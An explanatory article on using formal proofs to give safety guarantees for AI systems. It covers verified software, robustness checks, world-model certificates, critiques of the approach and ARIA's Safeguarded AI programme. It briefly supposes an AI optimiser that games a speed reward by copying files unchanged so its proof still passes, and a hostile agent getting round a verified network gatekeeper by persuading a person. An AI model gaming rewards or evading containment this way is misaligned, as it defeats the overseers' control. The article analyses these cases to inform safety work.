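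Such checks also idealise the gates, because a purely logical description ignores how long signals take to travel. To correct timing in the revised layout, the design software inserted 2,611 cells, almost a quarter of all the logic cells. Of these, 1,267 only delay signals that would otherwise arrive too early.

Hickey allows his theorems to rest on named assumptions from other fields, such as semiconductor physics. seL4's developers argue that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to test them by other means. Hickey can't test his yet because his chip still has to be made, with delivery estimated for 12 May 2027.

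## Which properties of AI systems a proof can cover

A proof about an AI system covers only the properties stated in its theorem, and some properties are much easier to state than others. The table lists the easiest first.

| Property | What people have to formalise | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A program's input-output behavior | The program and the required relation between inputs and outputs | Decompressing a compressed file returns the original |
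| Limits on access and information flow | The data, the parties and every channel between them | Published statistics reveal almost nothing about any one person |
| Robustness of a neural network | The network's arithmetic and a set of inputs | No small change to this picture changes its label |
| Effects on people and the physical world | The surroundings, human behavior and what counts as harm | The robot injures nobody |

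### Programs and learned algorithms

The theorem that the compression library lean-zip restores the original file on decompression belongs to the easiest category, because it involves nothing outside the program. Slides from June 2026 by Lean's developers show that it covers every file, every compression level and every output limit large enough for the file.

AI models can already do much of this work. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that, on a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

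A proof can sometimes also cover an algorithm that a neural network has learned. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program. The researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that this algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof is about the extracted program, so getting the guarantee requires running that program or showing that the network always agrees with it. Tegmark called it a toy example. Addition also has an exact definition, but nobody has one for a good answer to a medical question.

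### Access and information flow

Differential privacy limits what published statistics can reveal. It requires that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is a number chosen in advance. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether a particular person is in the data.

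Programs can protect private data in published results by adding random noise, which is easy to get wrong. Computers round decimal numbers, and the researcher Ilya Mironov used this rounding in an attack that recovered information the noise should have hidden. SampCert, a 2025 project by Jean-Baptiste Tristan, generates the noise with programs proved correct in more than 12,000 lines of Lean. Amazon uses it in a service for analysing shared data. The proof covers only what the published results reveal, so an employee could still copy the database.

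Another recent proof covers the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts on blockchains. The borrow checker decides which parts of a program may use or change a piece of data at a given moment. Ilya Sergey verified it in 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude did much of the routine work, and the proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

Limits on what an AI system can access are well suited to proof because the proof doesn't depend on how the AI's neural network works. For example, if an AI agent can reach the internet only through a small program that forwards messages to approved addresses, one could prove that the program never forwards a message to any other address, whatever the agent sends. This would hold even if the agent were hostile. But the agent could still persuade a person at an approved address to pass something on.

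### A neural network within a region of inputs

Nobody has a formal definition of "this picture shows a stop sign". Robustness avoids the need for one by comparing a network's answer for one input with its answers for nearby inputs. The following network has two inputs, *a* and *b*:

- *u* = max(0, *a* − *b*)
- *v* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 3)
- score = 3*u* − *v*

Suppose a positive score means "stop sign". For *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the score is 5. To prove that the answer stays the same when each input changes by up to 0.5, a verifier can calculate with ranges. *a* lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and *b* between 0.5 and 1.5, so *u* is at least 1 and *v* is at most 2. The score is therefore at least 3 × 1 − 2 = 1. These few operations prove that the answer is "stop sign" for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

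If the inputs can change by up to 0.75, the same method gives a lower limit of −1 and proves nothing, even though the lowest possible score is 0.5 and the answer is still safe. The method fails because it combines the smallest *u* with the largest *v*, although *u* is smallest when *a* is low and *v* is largest when *a* is high. A more exact verifier can split each "max" into two cases, depending on whether it returns zero. With 300 such units there can be up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of cases, so practical verifiers have to split only some units and use rough ranges for the rest.

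Even a perfect result of this kind guarantees little about how the network handles real stop signs. The original label may be wrong, in which case the network gives the same wrong label throughout the region. A photograph of the same sign from another angle differs greatly in most of its pixels, so it lies far outside the region.

### What an optimiser can still trade away

Suppose a company lets an AI system rewrite its compression software and rewards it for speed, provided that each version comes with a proof of lean-zip's theorem. The old version shrinks a 100 MB file to 20 MB in two seconds. The AI system writes a version that copies the file unchanged in a twentieth of a second, so the output is still 100 MB. Decompression also just copies the file, so the theorem holds and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

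The theorem rules out data loss, so the optimiser can't gain speed that way, but it can still do so by worsening any property that neither the theorem nor the reward covers, such as the size of the result.

The company can't fix this by requiring every file to shrink. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> files of *n* bits but only 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 shorter ones, so two different files would have to share a compressed version. If it requires good results on a list of sample files, the optimiser can recognise those and copy all others unchanged. The company wants good compression of the files its customers actually have. To state that requirement, it has to describe those files, and whether the description is accurate depends on facts about the world.

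### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for claims that depend on the world. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and several others who now run projects in this field. A guarantee has three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can relate outputs to inputs but not to their consequences.
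- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

For example, a cleaning robot starts in a long corridor, seven steps from a staircase. In the world model, each move takes it one step away from the stairs with probability 2/3 and one step closer with probability 1/3. The specification requires the robot's chance of ever reaching the stairs to be at most 1%.

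One possible certificate is a danger score of (1/2)<sup>*d*</sup> when the robot is *d* steps from the stairs. The score is 1 at the stairs and 1/128 at the start. Each move halves the score with probability 2/3 and doubles it with probability 1/3. The average new score equals the old one, since 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1/128 however long the robot runs. Since the score is never negative and equals 1 at the stairs, the chance of reaching them is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%.

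A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises. One neural network can steer a robot, and another can find a score with this property. The checker only has to confirm that, from each position, the expected next score is no higher than the current one. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis from May 2026, lists certificates of this type among the ways to verify systems with neural controllers.

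Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible world models, specifications and verifiers. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody understands, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from instructions in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI system, to a complete account of everything people want. Verifiers have levels from 0 to 10, and only the top three give strong guarantees. Level 9, for example, requires an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct relative to the world model.

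They also distinguish a safety specification from a reward. An AI system can always try to get more reward, but once it fully satisfies a specification, optimising for it further gains nothing. The compression example shows, however, that a separate reward can still lead a system to exploit whatever the specification leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with simple substitutes for "harm", which may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises against them.

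Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that proofs offer the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Their scheme would require even an AI system that nobody understands to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, as the sender of proof-carrying code does with a program. The scheme would work only if people could model physical, digital and social systems precisely, which Tegmark and Omohundro believe is possible.

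### Approximate models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while harm happens in the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain internal errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounted for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

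The robot's guarantee is just as vulnerable to a wrong assumption about the floor. If the floor is slippery and the robot is equally likely to move in each direction, it is certain to reach the stairs eventually. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this floor.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include uncertainty about itself. The robot's designers could assume only that the probability is always at least 0.6, instead of fixing it at 2/3. A danger score of (2/3)<sup>*d*</sup> then shows that the risk is at most about 5.9%. This bound is too high to meet the 1% requirement, but it applies to many more floors. The same method can handle people by allowing a range of behavior instead of predicting what each person will do.

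They also give a formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. This bound weakens as the number of steps grows. With one decision per second and an error rate of one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 92% after a day and only 7% after 30 days. The system may still be safe after 30 days, but the proof no longer gives much reason to think so.

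They also reply that an AI system can reliably carry out a dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to model. That doesn't quite show that a guarantee is possible, because a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work and an attacker needs only one.

### Missing definitions of harm

Dickson also objects to claims such as "this machine cannot produce harmful DNA". He argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

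Even with unlimited computing power, we could not define every kind of harm. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so testing its authenticity would not show whether it is misinformation.

A commenter on Dickson's article argues that he attacks a broader claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. They suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but not a simulation of the body. They also accept an upper limit on the probability of failure, while Dickson writes as if they always wanted a failure rate of zero.

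The narrower claim is realistic but gives less assurance, because a machine that refuses every sequence on a list may still make a dangerous one that nobody has listed. Dickson is right about "harmless" and the commenter is right about "not on the list", so a buyer needs to know which of the two properties a manufacturer has proved.

### Guarantees that expire

A world model can also become outdated. Dickson expects guarantees to hold for short periods at best. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that designers should assume conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will change them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

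New physics is probably the least of these problems, because current theories are extremely accurate under everyday conditions. Human behavior and technology change much faster. The proposal for self-driving cars in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore includes monitors that check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with fewer requirements and weaker assumptions takes over. This only works for assumptions that sensors can check in time.

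The buyer of a verified machine also has to know that it is the machine the proof describes. Dickson argues that this would require continual inspections, and that users of an online chatbot can't inspect it. Ammann's thesis treats how to confirm the match as an open question and mentions cryptographic methods and secure hardware as possible starting points.

The objections are much weaker against claims about software and communication protocols, whose rules people designed and can write down. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A verified operating system would be harder for an AI system to break into, but it would not make the AI system's advice honest.

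### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple had a chance to test his ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, aimed to show that AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Such a demonstration was meant to build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford (2025) reported that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

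ARIA has since narrowed the programme. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million strand on specialised machine learning and moved the money to general verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from being openly available.

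Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the new thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027.

The teams from the first round can finish their projects. One of them, which works on supply chains for medicines, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and started developing AI systems with companies. A lot of modelling has to happen before anyone can prove something about a real supply chain.

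ARIA did not give as a reason that guarantees about the physical world had proved impossible. Still, the programme has moved from the kind of claim its critics doubted most to the kind they doubted least.

By early December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A rolling call offers further teams £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Teams must state which attacks they consider and what they assume. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team tries to break each verified system. Ammann also suggested proof checkers as a target, which seems sensible after the errors of 2026.

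### Companies that verify software

Metz reports in the New York Times that the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to use AI to verify the world's software with Lean. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, co-leads &Truth. Verifying a program by hand can take experts years, and the companies want AI to do it in hours or days.

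These are still aims, and Metz describes the specification as a major obstacle, because designers can't foresee everything that users and attackers will do.

Established companies have started with components whose purpose is relatively clear. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust and verifying it in Lean. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, so engineers don't have to write it in a special style. Son Ho, who works on the project, says "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." A Google team is developing a way to put Lean specifications next to Rust code that bypasses the language's usual safety checks.

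Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has joined the messaging service Signal and Lean's developers in a project called Signal Shot. They want to verify both Signal's protocol and the Rust program that implements it. Such a proof could cover how the program encrypts a message, but not what the recipient does after reading it.
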